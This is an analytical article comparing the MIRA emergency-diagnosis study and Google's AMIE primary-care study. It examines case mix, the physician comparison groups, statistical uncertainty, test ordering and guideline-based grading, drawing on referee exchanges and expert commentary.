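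The conditions in the MIRA study are common, but the study doesn't include them in their usual proportions. The team cites national figures showing that urinary tract infections caused about 1.66 million emergency visits in the United States in 2022 and pneumonia about 1.2 million, compared with about half a million for gallstone disease. MIRA's set has 129 patients with an inflamed gallbladder but only 78 with pneumonia or a urinary tract infection. The comparison is rough, since the national figures include people who went home. Still, the team says these two infections were harder for both MIRA and the doctors, so a more typical mix would probably have lowered everyone's score.

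The team added its 80 admission-or-discharge cases because two referees asked how MIRA would handle patients who did not need to be admitted. MIMIC-IV could not supply such cases because it has no written history or examination for patients who went straight home from the emergency department. Half of the new cases were pneumonia and half were pulmonary embolism. Doctors have short scoring systems for estimating whether these patients can safely go home, CURB-65 for pneumonia and sPESI for pulmonary embolism, so the cases have fairly clear right answers. The team did not tell MIRA to use either score.

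MIRA erred only on the side of caution in these cases, but the team created or adjusted the patients' histories and test results, so the cases lack the main strength of the rest of the study. All 80 patients also had a serious disease. Many people discharged from an emergency department had chest pain or a cough that turned out to be harmless, and the study did not test whether MIRA would recognise that.

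### AMIE's scripts

The difficulty of a written scenario depends heavily on how obvious the writers make the disease. The physician among AMIE's referees called one example in the manuscript "really contrived". The patient had pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour, usually in the adrenal gland, that releases adrenaline-like hormones, and showed the classic combination of headaches, sweating and high blood pressure. The referee said the disease does not usually present so obviously, and wondered what the other cases were like.

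Palepu and colleagues largely conceded the point about this case, replying that they had designed it to test whether a doctor would recognise a rare disease that is dangerous to miss, and had provided ample clues early on. They added that other scenarios involved unusual symptoms, uncertain diagnoses or several diseases at once. They gave the referees a list of all 120 scenarios, including 20 used only for development, and two scenarios in full, which ran to more than 70 pages with the conversations.

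Another referee was satisfied that the scenarios covered diverse and common diseases, but a list of conditions doesn't show how heavily the scripts hint at the answer. The physician, however, wrote that the two full examples gave reason to be wary of the rest. Google eventually agreed to release all 120 scenarios, which would let outside doctors judge for themselves. Being able to check the scripts matters more for AMIE than for MIRA, because AMIE's cases are not based on real patients.

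The even split of scenarios among five specialties is also artificial, because a primary care doctor's patients are not spread evenly across them. The Financial Times reported that AMIE's inventors acknowledged limits in the case mix and the text format.

The two-day gap between visits is a smaller problem. Some scripts describe weeks passing between visits, during which a real patient might forget much of the advice, stop a drug because of side effects, or see another doctor. An actor can mention such things only if they are in the script or the actor thinks of them. The study is therefore a better test of updating a plan with new information than of looking after someone over months.

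### Text only, but with scans

The Next Web also wrote that the systems worked from "clean, text-only case notes", with no physical examinations and no scans. This is mostly wrong about MIRA, which had to question the patient to get the history and could request examination findings and radiologists' written reports, as the doctors could. MIRA never looked at an image or physically examined a patient itself.

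When MIRA receives a written report, a person has already done much of the work. In the pneumonia case, for example, a radiologist had already spotted the dense area in the lung. Ferber and colleagues argue that hospital doctors also rely partly on reports from radiologists and pathologists. This argument works well for CT scans but less well for the physical examination, which emergency doctors normally do themselves. MIRA learned of the patient's weak breath sounds only because a doctor had listened to the chest. In a real hospital, somebody would still have to do that, and the team told a referee that it expects examinations and conversations with patients to remain human-led for the foreseeable future.

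The conversations in both studies were text. Oliver, Pope and Unni raised this in their statements to the Science Media Centre, and Xing wrote that AMIE's set-up is "quite different from how doctors actually work with patients". Ferber and colleagues accept that some of the original decisions in Boston may have rested on unrecorded impressions from meeting the patient. Neither the patient agent nor a text chat can reproduce those impressions.

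Typing also puts doctors at a disadvantage to MIRA and AMIE, which work only with text. When a patient types, the doctor can't see that they are grey, sweating and too breathless to finish a sentence.

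## The doctors the systems were compared with

The first manuscript on MIRA compared the system with four residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) and two specialists. All three referees objected to this group. One noted that none of the six had board certification in emergency medicine, the formal specialist qualification in that field. Another wrote that residents' performance would naturally vary because they are early in their careers. The third, a surgeon, pointed out that some of the residents had very little experience and that the paper offered no other evidence of the doctors' quality.

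### From six doctors to ten

Ferber and colleagues confirmed in their replies to all three referees that the group consisted of four residents and two specialists, so accounts that mention only two residents are wrong. They explained that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine. Residents provide most of the daily care in German emergency departments, supervised by specialists in internal medicine, surgery or anaesthesiology, so this mix is typical.

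This answers the complaint about certificates, but although the study's staffing resembled that of an emergency department, the doctors had no supervision. A resident doctor in Germany can call a senior colleague when unsure about a case. In the study, one doctor handled each case alone, while MIRA had a second model, o1-preview, to plan its next steps.

The team nevertheless recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience, all of whom had worked in emergency care, and repeated the whole evaluation with them. It kept its code private while doing so because the documentation named the target diseases and the new doctors might have read it. The new doctors' results became the paper's main comparison, and most of the original group's results moved to the supplementary material.

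The new group got 78.1% of diagnoses right, compared with 71.1% for the old one. Replacing one small group of doctors with another cut MIRA's lead by two-fifths, from 50 cases to 30. MIRA still did better than the new group, so the trainees' inexperience could not explain the whole result. Two referees wrote that adding the new group had strengthened the work.

The addition did not fully meet the original request for board-certified emergency physicians. The United States, where the cases come from, certifies doctors in emergency medicine, so the team could have looked for some there. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from seniority. In the supplement by Ferber and colleagues, 6.8% of drug entries from the senior, board-certified group duplicated another entry, compared with 0.7% in the mixed-seniority group and 4.6% for MIRA. Extra years of experience are unlikely to cause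 duplicate prescriptions. The habits of one or two doctors are a more likely cause, and they can greatly change the average in a group of four.

### Why 311 cases do not make up for four doctors

Jacko told the Science Media Centre that the small number of physicians limits how firmly anyone can interpret the differences in performance. Jacko also counted the matched comparison, in which MIRA and the doctors worked on the same cases, as a clear strength of the study. Both remarks are right, because matching prevents one side from getting easier patients but doesn't make four doctors typical of their profession.

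The study divided its 311 cases among the doctors in each group, so each board-certified doctor saw about 78 and each doctor in the mixed-seniority group saw about 52. A referee asked whether all the doctors had seen all the cases. Ferber and colleagues replied that combining several doctors' verdicts on one patient would not be realistic in an emergency department. But because doctors in the same group saw different patients, it is hard to tell whether one who scored badly was weak or had more difficult cases.

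If four Germans each played 78 games of chess to test how well Germans play, we would learn quite precisely how good those four are, but much less about Germans in general. More games would not help much, because they would only measure the same four people more exactly.

The same reasoning can be put into numbers. Suppose that k doctors share n cases, that doctors in general get a proportion p of such cases right, and that their individual accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of s (a measure of how far a typical doctor is from the average). The group's score then differs from the profession's average by a typical error of about

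√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as cases are added. The table uses assumed values of 78% for p and 8 percentage points for s. The value of s is a guess for illustration.

| Doctors | Cases | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (MIRA's board-certified group) | 311 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3,110 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 311 | 2.7 |
| 21 (as in AMIE's study) | 100 | 4.5 |

Testing ten times as many doctors would cut the error in estimating the profession's average by about two-fifths, but adding cases in the same proportion would barely reduce it. With an error of 4.6 points, the profession's average could plausibly be nine points above or below the group's score. MIRA's lead of 9.7 points would only just exceed that margin. If doctors varied by 4 points instead of 8, the error would be 3.1 points and the margin about six, which the lead would exceed fairly comfortably.

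McNemar's test, which gave odds of less than one in a thousand that MIRA's lead was due to chance, leaves out this source of error. It treats the cases as a sample but the doctors as fixed, so it supports the conclusion that MIRA would also beat these four doctors on more cases of the same kind. Testing more copies of MIRA is unnecessary because every copy is the same system, and its two scores on the 311 cases differed by only two.

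MIRA also beat the six doctors in the mixed-seniority group, which is somewhat reassuring, but ten doctors are a small sample for generalizing about physicians. One referee had proposed writing in the abstract that the system "outperformed a cohort of six physicians in a simulated EHR environment". With the number updated, that wording is close to what the data can support.

### AMIE's 21 physicians

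Google's study used more doctors and fewer cases than the MIRA study. Its 21 primary care physicians averaged about five scenarios each, so one weak doctor could affect the overall result less. But under the table's assumptions, its estimate is no more precise than MIRA's, because it used only 100 scenarios.

The physician among AMIE's referees complained that the manuscript gave no information about these doctors' experience. Liévin and colleagues replied that it did. The doctors had a median of nine years in practice after residency, and the middle half had between five and twelve. The team then added a table listing each doctor's country, specialty and years of experience. Judged by years in practice, they were about as experienced as MIRA's board-certified group.

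The same referee was more worried after reading the doctors' conversations in two sample scenarios that Google had supplied. In one, the doctor's behaviour seemed "highly questionable" to the referee. The patient had rheumatoid arthritis, and the doctor jumped to that conclusion without asking further questions. The referee showed the conversation to other physicians, who also found it concerning. The doctor in the other scenario behaved much more as the referee expected.

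Two scenarios are too few to show how often this happened. According to Liévin and colleagues, Google chose them, partly based on their ratings, to show strengths and weaknesses in both AMIE and the doctors, so they were quite likely to include a poor performance by a doctor.

The team also argued that doctors vary in real practice too, that an OSCE probably makes them vary more, and that consistency is one of the advantages of AI. Consistency is a real advantage, but it doesn't settle the referee's question of whether these doctors were a fair baseline. A study needs more doctors when their performance varies more. And if the OSCE makes some doctors perform unusually badly, it accounts for part of AMIE's lead.

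The specialists' ratings cover all 100 scenarios, so they give a better picture of the doctors than two conversations can. The specialists judged the doctors' overall plans appropriate in 72% of first visits, 80% of second visits and 81% of third visits. That seems low for experienced physicians, although the reference plans followed British guidance that the doctors may not have used every day. But the specialists also found 90% of the doctors' first-visit plans free of significant error, so most of the first-visit plans they judged inappropriate had no such error. The figure for AMIE was 96%, a difference that chance could explain. At the third visit the gap was wider, 89% for the doctors against 98% for AMIE, and less likely to be due to chance.

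The referee dropped the objection when Google agreed to release all the scenarios. Another referee said the release covered the scenario prompts and AMIE's responses. Neither referee mentioned the doctors' side of the conversations, which outsiders would need in order to judge the baseline.

### Whether the same interface was fair to both sides

The surgeon who reviewed MIRA understood why the team wanted a like-for-like comparison, but argued that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The surgeon thought it would be wrong to conclude that MIRA would also do better at doctors' real work, which involves much more than software.

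Ferber and colleagues agreed with that conclusion but defended the design. They wanted to isolate the work that doctors do through the electronic record, which takes up much of their time in an emergency department. MIRA and the doctors had the same options, and only MIRA had a limit on conversation length.

Identical conditions matter because, if the doctors had met patients in person while MIRA read text, nobody could tell whether a difference in accuracy came from better judgement or better information.

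Identical conditions can be harder for people than for software. Hospital systems usually let a doctor order a full blood count or a set of clotting tests with one click. The team left out these panels so that a single click would not count as many correct choices. The doctors therefore had to tick each blood value separately in a list of about 250. MIRA only had to write a longer list, which it could submit in one request, so its limit of about 20 turns was a mild restriction.

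Doctors' habits caused a larger problem when the team compared how fully MIRA and the doctors recorded the drugs that patients already took at home. In the first manuscript, MIRA listed 94.6% of these drugs and the doctors 5.1%. Some doctors had written "continue home medications", a common hospital shorthand, and received no credit for it. A referee objected that the gap measured "compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence". The team had asked the doctors to enter the drugs individually, but it accepted the point and gave the shorthand full credit.

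The gap remained large in the final supplement by Ferber and colleagues, where MIRA recorded 95.2% of the drugs patients took at home, compared with 18.1% for the mixed-seniority group and 12.5% for the board-certified group. The team attributes this to emergency doctors dealing with urgent problems first and often leaving the full drug list to colleagues. One study it cites found that emergency physicians spent a median of 2.2 minutes per hour on this task. The team now presents the result as a measure of how complete the records are, and says explicitly that it does not prove MIRA is clinically superior.

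That explanation is plausible, but it raises a doubt about the other results. In the simulation, the doctors had no limit on the length of their conversations and no other patients waiting. If they still skipped work that seemed pointless for an imaginary patient, they may also have asked fewer questions and ordered fewer tests than they would in a real emergency. MIRA also requested more of the operations and other procedures in the records than the doctors did. One referee suggested a similar reason for this, that the doctors might have failed to get the full history from the patient agent and then made worse decisions.

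In the team's check of 90 cases, a physician with all the first-day data agreed with every recorded diagnosis, which fits this suspicion. The difficulty was probably in collecting the information, the part of the job that the interface changes most. This doesn't prove that the interface caused the difficulty, because knowing what to ask is also a clinical skill. Testing another group of doctors with spoken conversations and their usual test panels could have shown how much the interface hindered the others.

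The physicians compared with AMIE had a simpler task, chatting and filling in a questionnaire, but their results also depended on how much they wrote. At every visit, the widest gap on the 15 criteria was in whether the treatment plan was precise enough. Liévin and colleagues report that at the first visit, the specialists judged 96% of AMIE's plans precise enough, compared with 62% of the doctors'. In a clinic, a doctor who writes only "start an antibiotic" in a plan would still have to specify the drug and dose on the prescription. Short answers are a less convincing explanation for the specialists' judgment that, at the same visit, 87% of AMIE's plans recommended appropriate treatments, compared with 66% of the doctors'.

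## Whether the advantage lies in "obvious" diagnoses

MIRA's lead over the doctors would matter much less to a hospital if it held only where the answer was easy. Alexander Levi (2026) raised this idea the day after the papers came out, in a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant titled *Преимущество ИИ особенно заметно в случаях с "очевидной" диагностикой* ("AI's advantage is especially visible in cases with 'obvious' diagnosis"). Levi credited the point to the researchers and independent experts, gave appendicitis as the example, and added that MIRA ordered about twice as many tests as the doctors.

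Xing was probably one of those experts, because Xing's statement to the Science Media Centre includes the same example and the same remark about tests. But Xing makes a stronger claim, that MIRA's lead in accuracy is "mostly driven by conditions with clear test results", such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Xing says that MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, and that the gap between them was smallest there. Topol also called the gain "especially notable" for pancreatitis and appendicitis.

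"Especially" means that MIRA's lead per case was larger in these diseases than in others, while "mostly" means that these diseases supplied more than half of all the extra correct diagnoses. A disease with ten cases could show a large lead per case and still contribute little to the total.

### The lead in each disease

The supplement by Ferber and colleagues breaks down MIRA's 30-case lead over the board-certified group by disease. For McNemar's test, it counts the cases that only MIRA or only the group got right.

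| Disease | Cases | Only MIRA correct | Only board-certified group correct | MIRA's lead in cases | Lead in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
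| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 | 30 | 10 |

The percentages that Topol quotes for the two "clear" diseases match these counts. MIRA correctly diagnosed all 43 cases of appendicitis (100%), and the doctors 38 (88%). In pancreatitis, MIRA was correct in 40 cases (95.2%) and the doctors in 33 (78.6%). The two diseases make up 27% of all cases and account for 12 of MIRA's 30 extra correct diagnoses (40%), so most of its lead comes from other diseases.

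Pneumonia and urinary tract infection also account for 12 of the 30, from fewer cases (71 against 85). MIRA's lead over the board-certified group was about 17 percentage points in these two infections and 14 in appendicitis and pancreatitis, so Xing was wrong to say that the gap was smallest in the infections. Pneumonia had the largest gap of all eight. The smallest gaps were in pancreatic cancer, where there was none, and pulmonary embolism.

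Xing was right that MIRA had difficulty diagnosing these infections. The Decoder reports that on the full set of 574 cases, MIRA scored 77.6% in urinary tract infection and 72.4% in pneumonia, compared with 92.3% in pancreatitis. It misdiagnosed 19 of the 78 patients with these infections, about one in four. But the doctors scored even lower on these infections, so MIRA still had a large lead.

The claim that MIRA's advantage lies "especially" in obvious diagnoses is slightly better supported than the claim that it lies "mostly" there. MIRA led by 14 points in appendicitis and pancreatitis, compared with 8 points in the other six diseases combined. But its lead was also above average in the two infections, which weakens the contrast Xing drew. The smaller lead came almost entirely from the other four diseases, where MIRA led by only 6 cases out of 155.

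The comparison with the mixed-seniority doctors supports Levi and Xing more. Pancreatitis accounted for 14 of the 50 cases in MIRA's lead over that group and appendicitis for 8, or 44% together, so "mostly" is still wrong. But the lead per case was 26 points in these two diseases and 18 in the two infections, so "especially" is accurate as Xing meant it. The claim that the gap was smallest in pneumonia and urinary infection is wrong here too, because pneumonia had the second-largest gap after pancreatitis.

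### How much chance could change the ranking

All of these counts are small. In pancreatitis, MIRA and the board-certified doctors disagreed about nine cases, and MIRA was right in eight. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time (20 in 512). That is the lowest such probability for any disease in this comparison.

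But testing eight diseases gives eight chances of a fluke, so Ferber and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the lowest probability by eight, the next lowest by seven, and so on. This raises the 4% for pancreatitis to 31%, and the corrected figures for the other diseases are higher still. No single disease therefore gives firm evidence that MIRA was better than the board-certified group, and only pancreatitis, with a corrected probability of 0.4%, gives firm evidence that it was better than the mixed-seniority group.

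Combining diseases gives a somewhat clearer picture. In appendicitis and pancreatitis together, MIRA was right in 13 of the 14 cases where only one side was right. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. The figure is 3% for pneumonia and urinary infection, where MIRA was right in 19 of 26 such cases, and about a third for the other four diseases, where it was right in 16 of 26. These combined counts are only a rough guide, because Xing chose which diseases to pair after seeing the results.

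They do suggest a reading on which Levi's "especially visible" is fair. The doctors never got an appendicitis case right that MIRA got wrong, and they did so only once in pancreatitis, but seven times in the two infections. MIRA's lead in the infections was at least as big, but there were many cases that only MIRA got right and a fair number that only the doctors did. A hospital that replaced the doctors' judgement with MIRA's would lose almost no correct diagnoses in appendicitis and pancreatitis, while in the infections it would correct some mistakes and introduce others.

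The test set also has too few patients with these two infections. Ferber and colleagues cite national visit figures for five of the eight disease groups. Weighting the results by those figures raises MIRA's lead over the board-certified group in those five from about 12 points to about 15. This estimate is very rough, because the national categories are broader than the study's and the pneumonia result is based on 26 patients. Still, it goes against Xing's argument, which implies that the lead would shrink in a more typical department.

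### Were these diagnoses obvious?

The word "obvious" does not come from any of the seven experts in the London roundup, and it fits pancreatitis badly. The four experienced, board-certified doctors missed 9 of 42 pancreatitis cases. Their accuracy of 78.6% was almost exactly their average of 78.1% over all the diseases. Appendicitis was easier for them, but they still missed 5 of 43 cases.

An obvious disease also leaves little room for either side to outperform the other. If the doctors had diagnosed every case of appendicitis, MIRA could at best have tied with them. A large lead for MIRA is therefore evidence that the cases weren't obvious to the doctors who took the test.

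Xing's phrase, "conditions with clear test results", is better, though it covers more than two diseases. Doctors usually confirm a pulmonary embolism or diverticulitis with a CT scan, and an inflamed gallbladder with an ultrasound. If these three also count, diseases with clear test results account for 18 of the 30 extra diagnoses (60%), and "mostly" becomes true. But it is true only because these diseases make up 70% of the test cases, which is more than their share of the extra diagnoses.

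A test result can make a diagnosis obvious, but only to someone who orders the test. An inflamed pancreas releases the enzyme lipase into the blood, and a very high level nearly settles the diagnosis of pancreatitis. Ferber and colleagues told a referee that they had accepted a case only if the relevant evidence was on file, such as a lipase measurement for pancreatitis. Every patient with pancreatitis therefore had a lipase result available, but anyone who forgot to request it had to make the diagnosis without it.

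### How many more tests MIRA ordered

Xing's second objection was that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the extra information alone could explain its higher accuracy. This is a better argument than the one about obvious diseases.

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values that the Boston hospital measured in the first 24 hours, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified group and 34.6% for the mixed-seniority group. The hospital measured about 36 separate values per patient, so MIRA received about 18 results for a typical patient, the board-certified doctors about 10, and the mixed-seniority doctors between 12 and 13.

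Requests for tests that were not in the record came back as "N/A" and do not count towards these shares. Ferber and colleagues found that these requests made up a median of 13% of each order for MIRA and 9% for the board-certified group. Including them, MIRA ordered about 21 blood tests per patient and the doctors 11, so "roughly twice" is a fair description. But because the unrecorded tests returned no values, MIRA received only about eight more results per patient than the doctors did.

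Eight results can provide a lot of information or very little. In the pneumonia case in the supplement, MIRA asked for hematocrit, hemoglobin, white cells, red cells, platelets and four measures of the size and content of red cells. A hospital laboratory normally reports all nine from a single blood count. The simulation didn't group these tests, so a doctor who selected only white cells and hemoglobin got seven fewer results than MIRA without missing much that would help diagnose pneumonia.

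MIRA did not have more information of every kind. For most patients, it requested as much of the recorded imaging as the board-certified doctors did, but the doctors requested more in about 45 patients and MIRA requested more in 22. Among patients with pancreatitis, the doctors requested more in ten and MIRA in none. Scans often decide the diagnosis in several of these diseases.

MIRA had another advantage that the critics overlooked. In 36 patients, it requested the physical examination findings on record and the board-certified doctor did not, while in 7 only the doctor requested them. An examination costs almost nothing, and a doctor would rarely skip it with a real patient, but in the simulation getting the findings took a separate request.

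### Whether the tests explain the accuracy

One of MIRA's referees had raised Xing's point in the first round of review, suggesting that MIRA might simply have a lower threshold for ordering tests. In the second round, the referee wrote more bluntly that an agent that gains accuracy just by ordering more tests is not necessarily intelligent, "it is just expensive". The referee had wanted experiments to analyse and improve this behaviour.

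Ferber and colleagues replied that the typical gap was only seven values per patient, and that MIRA still requested about half of what the hospital had measured. They added that the extra requests were for cheap blood tests, not for scans, which cost more and can expose patients to radiation. Some of the blood tests, they said, were for safety, because doctors need to know how well the kidneys work before choosing the dose of many drugs.

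The second answer is weak. The hospital's list covers a whole day and includes values that arrived automatically as part of routine panels, so ordering only part of it doesn't show restraint. The answer about scans is much stronger, and Topol made the same point, writing that fewer scans offset the extra blood tests. That answer satisfied the referee, who wrote in the third round that the team had dealt with the efficiency critique.

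But cost was only half of the objection. A cheap blood test, such as lipase, can still reveal the diagnosis. The team's answers show that MIRA's accuracy did not come from expensive scans, but they don't show whether it came from the additional blood results. The answer about safety comes closest to addressing this, since a kidney test ordered to set a dose will rarely identify the disease, but the team did not count how many of the extra tests were ordered for this reason.

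In the study, the mixed-seniority doctors ordered more of the recorded blood tests than the board-certified doctors but got a smaller share of diagnoses right (71.1% against 78.1%). The two groups differed in experience, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that extra test results are not enough on their own for accurate diagnosis.

The results also vary by disease. Among the 44 patients with diverticulitis, MIRA obtained more of the recorded blood tests than the board-certified doctor in 40 cases and fewer in 4, but it led in diagnosis by only three cases. In pulmonary embolism, it obtained more blood tests in 36 cases and fewer in 8, and led in diagnosis by one case. In urinary tract infection, the difference in testing was smaller, at 29 cases to 14, but MIRA led in diagnosis by seven cases. Doctors diagnose that infection mainly from urine, so the extra blood tests are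 unlikely to explain MIRA's lead.

Pancreatitis is the disease that fits Xing's theory best. MIRA obtained more of the recorded blood tests than the doctors did in 38 of the 42 patients, and the doctors obtained more in just one. A single blood test can be decisive in pancreatitis, and MIRA's long lists probably nearly always included that test, lipase, while the doctors' short lists sometimes left it out. Counting how often each side requested lipase would show whether this is true.

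When the team checked 90 cases, a physician who had all the first-day data agreed with every recorded diagnosis. Agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than finding it, but the result still suggests that many of the doctors' mistakes began when they didn't ask for some of that data.

MIRA's lead would still be real in that case, because a doctor who forgets to order a lipase test for a patient with severe stomach pain has made a mistake. But a checklist or a standard set of tests for stomach pain might close much of the gap without any AI.

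### The cost-control component

The referee who called MIRA's approach expensive also proposed adding an "economic steward", a second agent that would monitor what the first one orders. The referee modeled this on MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that includes such a role. Ferber and colleagues cite a result in which MAI-DxO was more accurate than physicians and its diagnoses cost about 20% less.

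The steward that Ferber and colleagues describe would add up the cost of tests as a case goes on and check each request against guidelines. It could block a test that is unlikely to help or suggest a cheaper one. At the referee's request, the team specified that it should be stricter about scans than blood tests. They did not build it, so nobody knows how much accuracy MIRA would lose under a budget.

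Blood tests can also do some harm. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If the values were independent, a healthy person would have a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result among 10 tests and a 60% chance among 18. The real figures would be lower because many blood values rise and fall together. Still, each false alarm can lead to a scan that nobody would otherwise have ordered. MIRA's patients all had a serious disease, and the simulation stopped at admission, so the study could not measure this kind of harm.

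### An experiment that would separate the two

The cleanest test would swap the information between MIRA and the doctors. Ferber and colleagues have a record of what each side learned in all 311 cases. They could give MIRA the conversation, examination findings and test results that a board-certified doctor collected, and ask it only for a diagnosis. They could also give everything MIRA collected to doctors who had not seen the cases.

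If MIRA fell to about 78% on the doctors' information and the new doctors rose to about 88% on MIRA's, MIRA's lead would come from collecting more or better information. If MIRA stayed near 88% and the new doctors near 78%, the lead would come from interpreting the same facts better. A result in between would show how much each contributes. The first half of the experiment could be done without doctors, by running the software again on saved cases.

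A second experiment could test whether MIRA's advantage comes from requesting more tests or from choosing the right ones. The team could limit MIRA to ten blood values of its choice per patient, about as many results as the board-certified doctors received. If MIRA remained as accurate, the number of tests it requests would not explain its advantage. The team could also do the reverse and give the doctors their usual panels, including one for stomach pain that contains lipase.

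## Guidelines and old records as the standard of good care

Both teams could check a diagnosis against one recorded or scripted disease. Treatment was harder to score, because several plans may be acceptable and neither study could follow a patient to see which one worked. Each team had to choose a stand-in for good care, and the MIRA team chose different ones for different decisions:

| Decision | What the team compared it with |
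| --- | --- |
| AMIE's plans for tests, treatment and follow-up | Specialists' judgement on 15 criteria, six of them about guidelines |
| MIRA's operations and other procedures | The Boston hospital's records |
| MIRA's lists of drugs taken at home | The Boston hospital's records |
| MIRA's new treatments | Current clinical guidelines |
| The safety of MIRA's prescriptions | A physician's judgement |

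### How AMIE's plans scored

In a reply to a referee, Palepu and colleagues list the specialists' ratings for every criterion at every visit. Nine of the 15 criteria were yes-or-no questions. The other six used a four- or five-point scale, and the team counted the top two points as favourable. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with a favourable rating on nine of the criteria, with AMIE's figure first and the physicians' second.

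| Criterion | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Plan free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Inappropriate treatments avoided | 97 / 90 | 99 / 91 | 98 / 92 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Treatments agree with guidelines | 91 / 78 | 93 / 75 | 97 / 79 |
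| Treatments cite guidelines | 100 / 92 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 86 |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |
| No unjustified conflict with guidelines | 88 / 81 | 86 / 82 | 85 / 83 |

Across all 15 criteria and three visits there were 45 comparisons, and AMIE scored significantly higher in 26 of them.

The figures of 95% against 72% for an appropriate plan come from the first visit. Topol quotes two pairs of figures from the third visit, 95% against 67% for precision and 100% against 86% for "expert guidelines alignment". The second pair is mislabelled, because it measures the share of treatment plans that cited guidelines. The share that agreed with them was 97% against 79%, so the error understates AMIE's lead in agreement, which was 18 points rather than 14.

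AMIE's perfect score for citation is weak evidence of good judgement, because Google constrained the model's output so that it had to cite its sources. In one of the two scenarios that the referees saw in full, the guidelines AMIE cited also did not support some items in its plan. The physician among the referees compared AMIE's plan for pheochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, with BMJ Best Practice and noticed that the plan left out genetic testing. Google agreed and noted the omission in the paper's appendix.

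In the same exchange, a referee asked how a difference between 100% and 98% in follow-up advice could be highly statistically significant. Google traced the result to a software error that had affected five of the 45 tests, including all three on whether treatment plans cited guidelines. After the correction, the difference in follow-up advice was no longer significant, but the differences in guideline citation still were.

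### Whether the grading favoured AMIE

Jacko told the Science Media Centre that the comparison between AMIE and doctors was "somewhat asymmetric". Google had designed AMIE to retrieve guidelines and build its plans around them, and the graders then rewarded agreement with guidelines. Doctors do not work under the same constraint. Google had also chosen which version of AMIE to test based partly on automatic scores for guideline agreement.

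The physicians had the same library of guidelines and could read it for as long as they liked after each consultation. At the second and third visits they selected applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE did, and the small difference at the first visit could easily be due to chance. But a person still has to read a long guideline and copy out the relevant parts, which AMIE does in about a minute. Some of AMIE's lead in agreement probably reflects this difference in effort.

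The grading allowed for good reasons to depart from a guideline. The questionnaire covered whether doctors had done so on purpose and why, and one criterion gave credit for a justified conflict. AMIE had no significant lead on that criterion at any visit.

Of AMIE's 26 significant leads, ten are on guideline criteria, six are on precision, and ten are on matters such as whether the plan was appropriate and whether it recommended the right tests and treatments. So the asymmetry Jacko describes can't directly explain most of the result. It may have had some indirect influence, because the scenarios' reference plans follow the same British guidance, and a specialist who thinks of good care in those terms would probably prefer a plan that also follows it.

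Google also had specialists rate broader features of management reasoning, such as how a plan handled competing priorities. AMIE did well on these, but the scoring scheme was new. The physician referee objected that nobody outside the project had validated it, and the team agreed and called it a pilot. The 15 main criteria have somewhat better support. The first manuscript relied on one specialist per case. The team later increased this to three, and agreement among the specialists was "substantial" by the usual statistical convention.

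### Completeness and correctness

Jacko's other criticism is that AMIE's plans were more precise and complete but not clearly more correct. An example from Topol helps to test this. For one patient, the physician wrote only "give an antibiotic", while AMIE prescribed amoxicillin 500 mg by mouth, three tablets a day for seven days, and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy.

AMIE's answer is more useful if amoxicillin is the right drug. If the patient has a virus, both answers are wrong, and AMIE's is just wrong in more detail. The allergy check is different, because it could prevent serious harm and the physician's answer doesn't mention it. (The physician may well have intended to ask.)

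The ratings support Jacko's point about harmful advice. The physicians avoided inappropriate treatments in at least 90% of their plans at every visit, and AMIE's lead over them was statistically significant only at the second visit. Most of the physicians' plans were also free of significant error.

But AMIE had a large lead in recommending appropriate treatments, and the physicians fell short on this in roughly a third of their plans. They seldom recommended something inappropriate but quite often left out something the graders wanted. "Completeness" makes this sound minor, but a patient who needs two drugs and gets only one has received the wrong treatment, even if that drug is correct. How much an omission matters depends on what the physicians left out, and the ratings do not distinguish a missing essential drug from a missing optional one.

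### British guidelines for doctors in India and Canada

The referee who questioned the use of British guidelines also asked whether the physicians would have done better under local ones. Palepu and colleagues conceded that the physicians might not have known the British guidance well from everyday practice. But they replied that doctors in other countries also use or adapt it, and that everyone in the study could consult it.

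Access to a guideline helps a doctor who doesn't know the recommended treatment, but it helps less when the doctor already has a habit that works. Countries can reasonably recommend different antibiotics because resistant bacteria are more common in some places than in others. A physician in India who follows local guidance on antibiotics might therefore lose marks when graded against another country's guidelines, without making any mistake.

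The size of this effect is unknown. The physicians did well at selecting applicable guidelines, which suggests that they could find what they needed in unfamiliar documents, but their treatments agreed with those documents less often than AMIE's did. Specialists could regrade the existing plans against Indian and Canadian guidelines without any new consultations. Only Google could arrange this now, because it is not releasing the physicians' answers. It told the referees that a release would need new contracts with more than 20 clinicians.

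### Is following guidelines a good thing?

Valencia and Topol doubt that guidelines are the right standard. Valencia called AMIE's close adherence to them an "orthodox approach" that may or may not help in real settings, where doctors have to adapt to each case. Topol argued that guidelines are written for the vast majority of patients and don't account for an individual's fears, costs and earlier experiences, and that many are based more on expert opinion than on evidence. He worries that "over-adherence" could erode the human side of medicine.

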